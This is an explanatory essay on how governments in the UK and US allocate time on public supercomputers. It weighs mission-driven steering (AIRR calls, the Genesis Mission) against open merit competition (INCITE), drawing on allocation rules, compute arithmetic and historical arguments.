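# Directing public compute to chosen missions: the arguments and the historical record

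## How time on public supercomputers is shared out

Public compute is computing capacity that a government owns or pays for and offers to outside users, usually for free. Much of it is in supercomputers, which link thousands of processors to work on one problem at once. Climate scientists, chemists and astronomers have relied on these machines for decades. More recently, governments have begun buying machines built around GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. The UK has the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public AI supercomputers. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, puts the cost of its first stage at £250 million for two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The US has the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which pools public and donated compute for researchers and teachers.

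More people want time on public supercomputers than can have it, so scientists often decide who gets it by judging each other's proposals. But a government may also have a mission, which is a goal it sets above the level of the reviewing panel, such as fusion power or home-grown AI. Mission steering is any rule that directs public compute toward missions.

### Applications instead of prices

The obvious way to ration scarce computing time is to charge for it, as cloud companies do. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025) proposes a market inside large shared computing systems, where groups with spare capacity sell it to groups that need more and prices adjust regularly, perhaps weekly.

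Selling supercomputer time at market rates works if users have budgets, and if the size of a budget is a decent guide to how much the work matters. Most university researchers don't have the budget. The average award from INCITE, a yearly competition for time on the US energy department's largest machines, is equivalent to several million dollars, according to Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026), in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* gives "acute under-provision" of specialised compute for researchers as the reason AIRR exists. Charging market rates would give the hours to people who could already buy them elsewhere. It would also do little to reduce concentration of capability, the degree to which only a few organisations or countries can train and study advanced AI.

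There is also a fairness argument for allocating time by review rather than by price. *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop, 2026) starts from the idea that a fair division satisfies people's claims in proportion to their strength. Ability to pay is a poor measure of the strength of a claim on a machine that taxpayers bought. Reviewing written applications is an attempt to measure that strength directly.

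Price still plays a small part in how time is shared out. INCITE charges companies the full cost if they want to keep their results proprietary. The *AI open access call*, a 2026 competition run by UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, caps free compute at 35% to 70% of a company's project costs, depending on the firm's size and the kind of work.

### From call to expiry

An allocation is an award of a fixed amount of machine time to a named project for a fixed period. The usual unit on AI machines is the GPU hour, one AI chip used for one hour. Many US centres count in node hours instead, a node being one multi-chip unit of a supercomputer. (Isambard-AI has four chips to a node, so the two units differ by a factor of four there.)

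UKRI, for example, offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI in its call, about a sixth of what the machine can supply in a year. Each applicant could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, to use over six or twelve months, so there was enough for at most 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. The work had to fall within AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research or quantum technology. Applicants had until 17 July to describe the team, state the hours they wanted and answer the questions that reviewers would score. Among other things, they had to show that they had used GPUs before and that progress now depended on getting more of them.

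UKRI staff then check eligibility, and applicants review each other's proposals. Each applicant reviews up to five, and anyone who misses the reviewing deadline forfeits their own proposal. Separate reviewer pools stop applicants from improving their own ranking by marking down a competitor. The scores sort proposals into three tiers. The top tier receives hours first, with a partial lottery if there aren't enough for every proposal in it. A lottery in the middle tier can then allocate any remaining hours. UKRI and government officials make the final decision.

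The more traditional arrangement is merit review, in which a panel of outside experts judges projects by their scientific quality, whatever their subject. INCITE used 109 experts for its 2026 awards, while engineers at the computing centres separately checked whether each team's software was ready for the machine. Berrill and colleagues report that 88% of the 142 proposals were meritorious and that 75 won time. Much of the choice is therefore among proposals that already deserve time, and even a slight preference for certain subjects could decide which of those win.

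Allocation by panel is slow: applications for INCITE's 2027 projects were due by 15 June 2026, and the projects start on 1 February 2027. UKRI's earliest start date was five weeks after its deadline. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed the operators of UK research computers, who said that allocation reviews took 60 to 100 person-hours. The team concluded that this manual work limits the system's growth more than hardware does.

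The winner gets an offer letter, a login and a place in a queue. Each job that the team submits comes with a request for a number of chips and a maximum running time, and a program called a scheduler ranks the jobs that are waiting. Zachariadis and colleagues give the usual rule as a weighted sum:

$$\text{priority} = w_1(\text{time waited}) + w_2(\text{fair share}) + w_3(\text{service class}) + w_4(\text{job size}) + \dots$$

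The fair-share term in a job's priority score falls as the user's recent usage rises. The job with the highest score runs first, and the scheduler fits smaller jobs into gaps where they won't delay others. Administrators choose the weights in the score, so they can set policy here too, though few outsiders would look for it there. In a simulation of a busy machine, Zachariadis and colleagues found that average waits ranged from 342 to 380 minutes across four well-tuned settings, and no setting was best on every measure. When they replayed real records from a US cluster with about a quarter of its capacity in use, the choice of rule hardly mattered, since priority is useful only when the machine is full.

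Projects can lose hours that they do not use in time. DiRAC, the UK's computing service for theoretical physics and astronomy, cancels unused credits every quarter. At the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, which hosts one of the INCITE machines, ALCF's *Pullback Policy* allows the centre to take back up to 75% of a project's remaining hours if it has used less than 10% of its award by 1 September. Centres reclaim time before the year ends because a large backlog cannot fit into the last few weeks. At NERSC, another US energy department centre, the median project in 2023 had used only 46.5% of its award with about 80% of the year gone, according to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*. Other projects risk running out early, and NERSC reports that 24% had already spent nine-tenths of their hours by October 2024. The centre returns unused time to the department's programme managers, who reallocate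 it at their own discretion, without a panel.

### Four levers and an override

A government can steer at several points on this path, and the earlier it acts, the less the later stages can undo.

The strongest way to direct public compute to a mission is to build a machine for that purpose alone. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, has its own £1.2 billion supercomputing programme, and the hardware is committed to weather and climate for as long as it lasts.

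A reserved share is part of a machine's time set aside for one body or purpose before anyone applies. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published by DSIT, then the science department, promised dedicated AIRR time to two government bodies and left each to decide how to use it. The AI Security Institute does safety research, which includes work on making AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, and on testing them for dangerous abilities. The Sovereign AI Unit backs British AI companies. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* says that companies in the unit's portfolio can receive up to 1 million GPU hours.

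A themed call is a competition open only to projects on listed subjects. Reviewers still choose the winners, but fewer people can enter. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) was the first that ministers described as "mission-driven". It offered between 200,000 and 1 million GPU hours for work in materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technologies or AI-driven discovery.

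The weakest way to direct computing time toward national priorities is to add them to the scoring criteria, where excellent science can still outweigh them. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* lists alignment with national priorities, along with merit and impact, as a basis for AIRR awards. The influence was weaker still for AIRR's mid-sized "Innovator" awards. UKRI wrote in 2025 that it was "particularly keen" on projects serving the government's five missions, which included economic growth and clean energy, but none of the five questions for reviewers mentioned those missions.

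The levers combine. UKRI's 2026 call restricted the subjects and then scored proposals on how well they fitted them.

An emergency override suspends the normal queue and takes back time already awarded. UKRI and its parent department reserve the right to pause any project under the 2026 call to make room for "urgent national requirements". Several governments made room this way for COVID-19 research in 2020.

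### Hours are not money

Governments steered research grants long before they steered compute, but machine time is much more awkward to give out than grant money.

A funder that finds no good fusion proposals this year can hold the budget over until next year, but computing time cannot be saved. Isambard-AI provides more than 5,000 GPU hours every hour, and any that nobody uses are lost. A reserved share with too few good projects to fill it therefore wastes capacity, unless the centre lets other users have the spare time.

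Awards of machine time also don't cover salaries. UKRI's call offers compute but no funding. Berrill and colleagues tell INCITE applicants to ask themselves whether they have people ready to do the work, and give "I'm waiting to hire a postdoc" as the wrong answer. Even established users can be limited more by people than by machine time. One scientist interviewed for *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015) decided how many simulations to run each year based on the time it took to manage them, not the speed of the machine.

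Computing hours are also useless without data and working software, and INCITE asks applicants for evidence that their code already runs well at close to the proposed scale. These requirements limit what directing computing time to chosen missions can achieve. Unlike a grant, which can create a research group, machine time mostly speeds up the work of existing groups. A themed call in a field with few such groups will therefore probably attract few strong bids, even if the country badly needs the results.

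### What a GPU hour amounts to

Developers usually state the size of an AI training run in arithmetic operations, so comparing an award of time with a model requires a conversion. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) reports that the machine has 5,448 chips. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, they could supply 47.7 million GPU hours, or roughly 47 million after allowing for repairs. The same paper puts the cost at over £300 million across five or six years. If the chips are always busy, a GPU hour therefore costs the public a little over £1, and a million-hour award is a gift worth a little over £1 million.

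Each chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training, according to NVIDIA, its maker. That is about $10^{15}$. Real training falls well short of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, suggests aiming for more than 40% of it. Taking 40%:

$$10^{15} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 0.4 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations per GPU hour}$$

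A full year of Isambard-AI then comes to about $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

The 40% is uncertain because measured values vary a lot. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on H100 chips, which are of the same generation as Isambard-AI's, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% on newer ones. The best check is *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The model has open weights, meaning that its developers published the trained parameters so that others can run and study it. Its largest version took $6.74 \times 10^{24}$ operations and about 6 million GPU hours on the same type of chip as Isambard-AI's. That is $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ operations per GPU hour, before counting failures and downtime, so the round figure is somewhat generous.

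The conversion from GPU hours to operations can be badly off for a single project. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) records 574,564 GPU hours on Jean Zay, a French public machine whose H100 section supplies 12.75 million GPU hours a year. The usual estimate for training is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). With 7 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens, that gives about $10^{23}$ operations, well under a fifth of what the conversion would predict from the hours.

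Official documents tend to use a different measure, the "AI exaFLOPS". An exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. Isambard-AI's published figure is 21, but the arithmetic above gives about 5.4. The difference comes from two doublings in NVIDIA's datasheet, neither of which applies to a training run in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. The chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the datasheet doubles the rate again for "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros when the data contain enough of them in the right pattern.

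Scientific simulation often needs 64-bit arithmetic, at which Isambard-AI delivers about 0.25 exaFLOPS. Frontier, the US machine at Oak Ridge, has a 64-bit peak of about 2 exaFLOPS, roughly eight times as much. Comparing that peak with Isambard-AI's lower-precision figure of 21 exaFLOPS makes the British machine look ten times larger than Frontier. DSIT promises 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030 and defines the unit as a quintillion calculations a second, without stating their precision.

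### Who should get the time

Zachariadis and colleagues found that the people who run and fund these machines don't agree on what "fair" means. Some meant scientific merit, others equal access, a return in proportion to what each party paid in, or service to national priorities. Three views dominate the debate over directing computing time to chosen goals. Advocates of national missions hold that a government that pays for a scarce machine should use it for the country's most important goals. Advocates of open competition want expert reviewers to give the time to the best science, whatever its subject. Others want public compute to go first to valuable research that companies neglect because it earns them too little.

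## The case for directing public compute to national missions

The argument for missions has four premises: there is too little public compute for everyone who wants it, some goals are worth more to the public than others, a government can identify the more valuable goals, and concentrating computing time on a few of them achieves things that the same time spread over hundreds of unrelated projects cannot. If all four are true, a government that allocates computing time without regard to its goals wastes some of what it paid for.

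The British and US governments both acted on this argument in 2025. In its Compute Roadmap in July, DSIT announced a new way of allocating time on AIRR. In November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up American science with AI.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists usually justify public spending on research by arguing that companies invest too little because they can't capture all the benefits of a discovery. On this view, the state makes up the difference without favouring particular subjects. Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, thinks this understates what governments have done. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she traced the internet, satellite navigation and touchscreens to American public agencies, which often had a purpose of their own, such as defence. She concluded that governments should openly choose directions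 for innovation and invest in them.

A mission is more specific than a direction. In a 2018 report for the European Commission, Mazzucato said that a mission should matter to ordinary people, have a measurable target and a deadline, be ambitious but realistic, involve several disciplines and industries, and leave room for competing solutions. Putting a person on the Moon by the end of the 1960s meets these criteria, but advancing space science does not, because nobody could say when it was finished. To leave room for competing solutions, the government chooses the problem and lets researchers choose the method.

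### Britain's big bets

DSIT complains that the old British system put "system utilisation over outcomes", so operators could count a full machine as a success whatever its jobs were for. But leaving machines idle is also wasteful, and DSIT gives no figures for how much unimportant work they were doing. Its more concrete complaint is that Britain ran separate systems for separate disciplines. A project that mixed AI with plasma physics might suit none of them, and companies and newcomers struggled to work out how to apply.

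DSIT's new model has five principles. DSIT will prefer projects that fit the government's plans ("Backing our national priorities") and large research programmes that might change a field ("Big bets over small wins"). Anyone may apply, but DSIT will not spread compute hours thinly to satisfy everyone ("Inclusivity, but not equality"). The other two are about speed, in ordinary awards and in a crisis, and a merit panel could adopt them just as easily.

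There are three tracks for access. A general track offers shorter projects and a simpler application, partly to attract new users. A mission track runs themed calls for longer and larger projects. The third is the share reserved for the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit. DSIT doesn't say what percentage of the hours each track will get, so readers can't tell from the roadmap alone how strongly the government intends to steer. The industry body techUK welcomed the roadmap but wrote that the allocation model needed more detail.

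In November 2025, the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* named the five priority fields behind AIRR's themed calls, including fusion energy and medical research. Officials chose fields where Britain was already strong, that fit the government's industrial strategy and that offered openings for AI. They acknowledged that Britain cannot lead in every field. Machine time helps established groups most, which is a reason to build on existing strengths even if doing so might look like rewarding incumbents.

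The first mission-driven call opened the next day, and applicants had a month to respond. The UK government offered 8 million GPU hours across Isambard-AI and Dawn, enough for eight to forty projects at the sizes it allowed. As with the Innovator awards, it said it preferred work that served its five missions.

The UK government's next call, in 2026, kept the same fields but cut the minimum award to a quarter of its previous size, raised the maximum by 40% and asked for projects "of all scales". It also dropped the line about the five missions. The sixth category, AI for scientific discovery, now included work that the smaller Innovator awards used to cover, such as new algorithms, AI-assisted workflows and early-stage AI products. The list of subjects therefore excludes less than it seems to, because a researcher with no interest in fusion or drugs could probably still qualify.

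By Mazzucato's standard, these calls support fields rather than missions. "Fusion energy", for example, has no target or deadline. The AI for Science Strategy does contain missions in her sense, which the UK government describes as "specific, timebound, ambitious targets" and backs with up to £137 million. The first is to speed up research into new drugs and treatments. But applicants for machine time have to show that they fit a priority field, and they are not asked how much time their work would save in the search for a drug.

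### The Genesis Mission

Trump's order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and puts the Department of Energy in charge. The department owns 17 national laboratories, including those that house Frontier and Aurora, the two supercomputers on which INCITE allocates time.

The plan centres on the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to join the department's supercomputers to commercial cloud computing, federal datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. A researcher could then use an AI agent to propose an experiment, simulate it, run it on real equipment and feed the results back into the model. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 challenges for the platform to address, and 270 days to try to demonstrate it on one of them.

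On 12 February 2026, the Department of Energy published a list of 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission (*Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges*, 2026). They include fusion, the electricity grid, critical minerals, microchips, particle accelerators and digitising eighty years of nuclear records. The overall aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

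By July, more than 15 agencies had joined, and GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reported 33 challenges. Several of the additions combine one agency's data with the energy department's computers. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a plan to train models on veterans' health records so that doctors can detect disease earlier, and another to analyse more than 150 petabytes of space data. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a historical case for missions, saying that "America's greatest scientific achievements have been born of national mobilizations".

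Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, relies more on the danger of delay. He told Congress that AI models can speed up some scientific work by a factor of 100 to 10,000, as reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). He argued that if a rival country adopts the new methods first, "they won't be 10% better. They'll be 1,000x better". But such speedups apply to particular computations, and a whole research programme also has to wait for experiments, permits and construction. His argument also supports adopting AI quickly in every field, and does not by itself favour any list of goals.

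### Grants first, machine time later

Genesis has so far steered grants much more than it has steered hours.

In March 2026, the Department of Energy invited proposals for about $294 million in research grants. Its briefing for applicants, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), explains that the grants come without computing time. Applicants had to describe the computing they needed, but only to help the department plan. After the grants had gone out, a separate process would allocate hours on machines at the laboratories or at private partners. The department expected demand to exceed supply, so a team that won money to train a model could still have to compete for computing time.

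In July, the Department of Energy chose 278 projects, of which universities lead 168 and national laboratories lead 87. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* reports more than 5,000 applications, which implies a success rate below 6%. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) promises the winners access to supercomputers but does not say how many hours they will get or which other users will lose hours.

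The president's order requires agencies in the mission to use the platform for research aligned with the challenges, as far as the law and their budgets allow. It does not set aside a share of any machine, so it doesn't settle the question either.

If Genesis had changed who gets time on the existing machines, the change should be visible in the yearly competitions. INCITE is the only main competition that has opened since the order. In April 2026 it began taking proposals for 2027, for up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora. ALCF's *U.S. DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2026* also announced up to 60% for the year before. INCITE still chooses projects on the quality and impact of the research and its fit with the machine, regardless of who funds them. The 2027 call does not mention Genesis. The changes that INCITE (2026) announced to applicants include the loss of a smaller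 machine, Polaris, but that loss is unrelated to missions.

The department's other big competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), was already easier to steer. It allocates 10% to 30% of the time on Frontier, Aurora and two smaller machines, including an estimated 20 million node hours on Frontier. According to the Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals*, the department's own programme managers select projects for research quality, "responsiveness to DOE and National priorities" and computational merit. The 2026–27 round opened on 17 November 2025, a week before the order, with decisions due by 29 May 2026, according to the department's *Proposal Submission Information*. The managers could therefore have favoured Genesis projects that spring without changing the rules. NERSC, whose 2026 applications closed in October 2025, also required every project to support the mission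 of the Office of Science, the department's basic research arm. That mission is much less specific, since the office funds everything from cosmology to chemistry.

Genesis has a stronger claim on new hardware. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists three Genesis-branded machines: Lux at Oak Ridge, and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne. Lux and Equinox will have about 10,000 GPUs each, nearly twice as many as Isambard-AI. Oak Ridge was installing Lux when it announced its Genesis projects. Researchers working on one of the 26 challenges, cleaning up nuclear waste, plan to use Equinox.

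The balance between grants and computing hours could change. A diagram in the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) lists "allocations" as a function of the American Science Cloud, the part of the platform that connects the laboratories' computers. If researchers start to get their time on Frontier through that system, the people who run Genesis could allocate computing time as well as grants.

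### What an extra hour is worth

Public compute is scarce. DSIT describes British systems as routinely oversubscribed, and *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil called the gap between what American researchers could use and what the laboratories have "massive". Scarcity means that somebody has to choose how to allocate compute, but it doesn't show that directing it to missions is better than allocating it by lottery.

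It's also hard to deny that some goals matter more than others. Most people would rather have cheap clean power than a slightly better model of a distant galaxy. The trouble comes in moving from the value of a goal to the value of an hour spent on it. Suppose that reaching goal $i$ is worth $W_i$ to the public, and that $h$ hours of computing give it a probability $p_i(h)$ of success. Then:

$$\text{value of one more hour} \approx W_i \times p_i'(h)$$

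where $p_i'(h)$ is how much that hour raises the chance of success. Take one goal that is worth ten times as much as another. If a million hours would raise its chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and would raise the lesser goal's chance by 2 points, the hours do twice as much good on the lesser goal.

Elected governments have a fair claim to judge $W$, because it depends on what the public wants, but estimating $p'$ is a technical matter that depends on whether a lack of computing is holding a field back. The fusion challenge in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* relies on irradiation facilities, heat-testing rigs and experiments with tritium fuel as well as on simulation, and more GPU hours won't speed up the tritium experiments. According to Zhang, Gil himself accepts that some problems don't yet have the data AI would need,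 and that others need methods nobody has invented.

The natural response is to let ministers choose the goals and experts choose the projects, and both programmes do roughly this. Expert panellists scored applications to the first British call, and the American grants went through merit review. Advocates of open competition also want experts to compare one fusion project with another, so the disagreement is limited to who should compare fusion with astronomy.

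### Can a government pick the goals?

The weakest of the four premises is that governments can identify the most valuable goals. Genesis is a good test of this premise because the department published its reasons.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, supports Genesis and wants Congress to fund it, which gives its criticism some weight. It argues that 26 challenges are too many, noting that the Manhattan Project had one goal. IFP also found that the challenges were "largely drawn from existing research projects" at the laboratories. For example, the nuclear reactor challenge builds on work at Idaho National Laboratory, and the grid challenge builds on modelling in Colorado. If the list mostly describes what the laboratories were already doing, the government has identified few new missions.

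Some of this has an innocent explanation. A laboratory with data, equipment and a trained team is a sensible place to send more resources, and starting from nothing would take years. But the published reasons are incomplete. Each of the 26 entries includes a paragraph headed "Justification". For buildings, the Department of Energy cites its expertise, its laboratories and its partnerships with companies. For biotechnology, it lists five facilities, and for critical minerals, it cites its datasets. These are reasons to think that the department could make progress, which scientists are good at judging. A separate paragraph describes the benefit to the country of each goal on its own. The department doesn't explain in the entries why it chose buildings over some other worthy goal, though ranking goals by public value was supposed to be the government's special contribution.

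The targets also vary in how specific they are. The nuclear target is to at least halve the time it takes to deploy a reactor and to cut operating costs by more than half, which is specific but has no date or baseline. The grid target is to improve electricity cost and reliability "by up to 10 percent", in the Department of Energy's words, which a 1% improvement would meet. IFP's summary gives the same target as at least 10%, which would make 10% the minimum instead of the maximum. "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos" is a field of research rather than a target.

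Genesis requires applicants to use AI but lets them work on almost anything the department cares about, from particle physics to groundwater. Fixing the method and leaving the goal open is close to the reverse of what Mazzucato recommends, but it makes sense if the real mission is to change how scientists work. Gil's measures of success, as Zhang lists them, fit that reading: computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the problem-solving ability of the models, and whether scientists adopt them. None of these measures a practical result such as a cheaper reactor, and DSIT's complaint about counting utilisation instead of outcomes would apply to most of them.

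Critics of mission-oriented policy would have predicted a long list. Karlson, Sandström and Wennberg (2021), in *Bureaucrats or Markets in Innovation Policy?*, argue that the evidence for targeted innovation policy is weak, and that governments lack both the information and the incentive to choose well. On incentives, IFP notes that different laboratories work on different goals, so a shorter list would leave some of them out, and members of Congress might oppose a programme that did nothing for their state.

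The department defends the list by saying that it chose each challenge for its potential to deliver "measurable benefits for the American people". Breadth was part of the plan. When the department published the 26 challenges, Kratsios was already looking forward to adding more from other agencies, and the list grew to 33 in July, the same month IFP was asking for fewer. This defence doesn't fully answer IFP, because 33 challenges with measurable benefits can still be too many to pursue at once. IFP also objected that the call for grants listed 21 topics that only partly matched the 26 challenges. The Department of Energy's explanation accounts for most of that mismatch. Its nuclear security agency would handle the security challenges separately, and four of the 21 topics were shared needs of the platform.

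Genesis also has a way to correct its mistakes. Smaller grants run for nine months, and after about six the department decides whether a project may compete for a larger award of $6 million to $15 million. To pass, a team has to measure whether AI improves on the existing way of working. The order also requires the secretary to review the list of challenges every year. Dropping failures quickly may matter more than choosing well at the start, but it is not yet known whether officials will use the reviews to drop a challenge.

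### The quarrel about new money

The order committed no funds. In December 2025, the department announced $320 million in awards under the Genesis name, but Zhang reported that some of the competitions for those awards had first opened in 2024, before Genesis existed. The awards Lockwood lists include $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running scientific software programme, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment in San Diego. He calls the money "recolored". As he understands it, the department took the later $293 million from other offices' research budgets and made those offices compete to get it back.

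These are two different charges. If a team receives the money it would have received anyway, for the same work under a new label, its research hasn't been steered and nobody has lost. The department does steer research when it takes money from one kind and offers it for another, but then some researchers lose funding. Advocates of missions can accept the second charge, because they propose moving resources toward chosen goals. They should still explain what the displaced research was worth, and the announcements contain no such explanation.

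Some of the money was new. A budget law passed in July 2025 gave the department $150 million for AI in civilian science and $115 million for its nuclear security agency, and the Republican chair of the House science committee credited it with "helping to kickstart Genesis". But IFP concludes that most of the funding came from the department's ordinary budget. For 2027, the administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing that would support Genesis. As of early July 2026, the House committee responsible had left it out of its bill.

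The department has responded by pointing to demand and to larger total commitments. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said that the number of strong proposals showed "even greater opportunities for future investment". The White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from federal agencies, without saying how much was new, and the Department of Energy announced more than $800 million from partners, partly in the form of computing. Strong demand for the grants does not show that researchers would have done less valuable work without them.

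### When concentration pays

The case for "big bets" depends on computing hours being worth more when concentrated on a few projects than when spread across many. Gil bases his version on scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with more data and computing. He told staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory that where a problem has "good data scaling laws", the team should keep enlarging its model and get "a lot more computation".

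Scaling laws on their own point the other way. They usually have the form

$$\text{error} = E_0 + aC^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the computing used, $E_0$ is the error that no amount of computing removes, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers measure. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, to take an illustrative value, then doubling the computing removes about 7% of the removable error, and the next 7% costs twice as much again. Each extra hour helps less than the one before it. With two equally valuable problems that follow the same curve, an even split produces less total error than giving everything to one.

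Concentrating compute on a few projects works better than spreading it widely when results have little value below some threshold. A model that predicts the properties of new materials, for example, may be useless until it is reliable enough to replace laboratory tests, and then become very valuable, so ten half-trained models would be worth less than one that works. Concentration also works better when many groups can reuse a single result that takes a lot of compute to produce, such as a shared foundation model. A funder who wants to concentrate compute should therefore be able to say where the threshold is, or who else will use the result.

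Measured this way, neither programme is very concentrated. The largest award in Britain's 2026 call is about 3% of a year's time on Isambard-AI. The Swiss model Apertus took more than four times as many hours as that award, on the same kind of chip. In the US, the $294 million averages about $1.1 million across 278 projects, although one nuclear energy project will receive $60 million over three years.

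A better argument for national missions is that governments can bring together things that no applicant could. A university team, however good its proposal, cannot arrange for the veterans' department to share health records for use on the energy department's supercomputers. A panel of reviewers cannot arrange it either, because they only choose among proposals. The UK government makes a similar point when it lists data, investment and "convening power" alongside compute as tools for its missions. But this gain comes from coordination, and a government could get much of it without reserving any machine time, by opening the data and letting anyone compete to use it.

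Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010), in *Technology policy and global warming*, argued that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are poor models for most modern problems because the government set the requirements and was the only customer. Clean energy, by contrast, has to attract millions of buyers, who care about price. In some of the Genesis challenges, however, the government is the customer. The Department of Energy estimates that cleaning up its nuclear sites will cost $540 billion. It owns the waste, holds thirty years of operating data and would use any better method itself. With fusion, the department can pay for the simulations, but power companies will decide whether to build the plants.

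## The case for open competition on scientific merit

Advocates of open competition accept that a government has to decide how many supercomputers to buy, but they object when it also decides which subjects get the computing time. They want anyone to be able to apply with any question, and experts to rank the proposals by quality and allocate time from the top of the list down. If fusion researchers submit the best proposals one year, fusion gets the most time without the government first declaring it a mission.

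Most advocates of missions also want experts to pick the projects within a field. The case for open competition therefore depends on the claim that competition should decide the balance between fields too, which is harder to defend.

### Why leave the subject open

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, made the best-known argument for open competition on scientific merit in his 1962 essay "The Republic of Science". He imagined a group of people assembling a very large jigsaw puzzle. If each person takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few will fit together. If one person directs everybody else, the group can go no faster than that person can think. The group does best when everyone works in sight of the others and responds to each new piece as somebody places it. Polanyi thought that science worked the same way. Scientists choose problems based on what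 others have just found, and the knowledge they need to choose well is scattered among thousands of people.

A similar argument applies to computer time. A team's case for a million node hours may rest on a colleague's new algorithm or last month's telescope data. An official who drew up a list of priority fields a year earlier could not have known about either.

Polanyi also doubted that anyone could predict which research would be useful. He recalled that when he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appeared on BBC radio in January 1945, neither could think of a practical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded that July. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science," he wrote, "you cannot shape it." But the bomb is an awkward example for him. Although no planner in 1905 would have funded relativity as a weapons programme, a heavily directed project built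 the bomb within a few years once physicists understood fission.

Vannevar Bush had run American research during the war and knew what central direction could achieve, but he told President Truman in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945) that peacetime progress came from "the free play of free intellects, working on subjects of their own choice". Bush wanted the government to pay for basic science because it would lead to better medicine, new industries and stronger defence, but he opposed letting officials choose projects by those benefits because he thought pressure for quick results would drive out basic research.

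The British version is the Haldane principle, named after Lord Haldane, who chaired a 1918 inquiry into the workings of government. The historian David Edgerton has argued that the principle isn't in Haldane's report and that politicians attached his name to it in the 1960s. Parliament defined it in the Higher Education and Research Act 2017 as the principle that decisions on individual research proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. Ministers must have regard to this when they fund or direct UKRI. The definition covers only individual proposals, so ministers can still choose themes. They could limit an AIRR call to six subjects, for example, without breaching the principle, though Polanyi would have objected.

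### How INCITE got most of the machine

The main practical test of open competition is INCITE, a US Department of Energy (DOE) programme that began at NERSC, originally a computing centre for fusion research. In 2004 the DOE Office of Science set aside 10% of its high-end computing for the wider scientific community, including companies, whether or not DOE funded their research, according to its *Allocation Procedure for Leadership Computing Systems*. That year 52 teams applied and three won time, according to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *INCITE Report* (2008).

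Also in 2004, a federal task force recommended that the country build a few "leadership" machines, larger than any it had, and open them to all researchers. The Office of Science planned to allocate at least 80% of the hours on these machines, at Oak Ridge and Argonne, through INCITE, its open competition. INCITE's share rose from 10% in 2006 to 80% in 2007, after the White House budget office asked for an increase.

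INCITE was not purely a merit competition in those years. Under the Office of Science's procedure, officials at several agencies, including the Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health, would list their high-priority projects, and reviewers would treat the lists as one scoring category. The head of the Office of Science made the final decision.

### Why the department took some of it back

By 2008, DOE was paying scientists to do research that needed the leadership machines, but those scientists had to compete with everyone else for the hours. A project could receive funding from a programme manager and then be denied computing time in a separate process. (Genesis applicants face the same risk today.) The advisory committee sent six reviewers, led by Marsha Berger of New York University, who recommended giving "a significant portion, but less than half" of INCITE's resources to the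 department's missions, through a separate selection process.

In its written reply, the DOE Office of Science at first attributed the recommendation to a shortage of time at NERSC and offered to upgrade that centre faster instead. But in March 2009 it changed the shares. Helland (2009), in *ASCR Facility Allocation Policy*, announced that INCITE would get between 60% and 85% of the leadership machines, and that a new programme, ALCC, would get between 5% and 30%. ALCC replaced a reserve of up to 10% that the head of the Office of Science had controlled.

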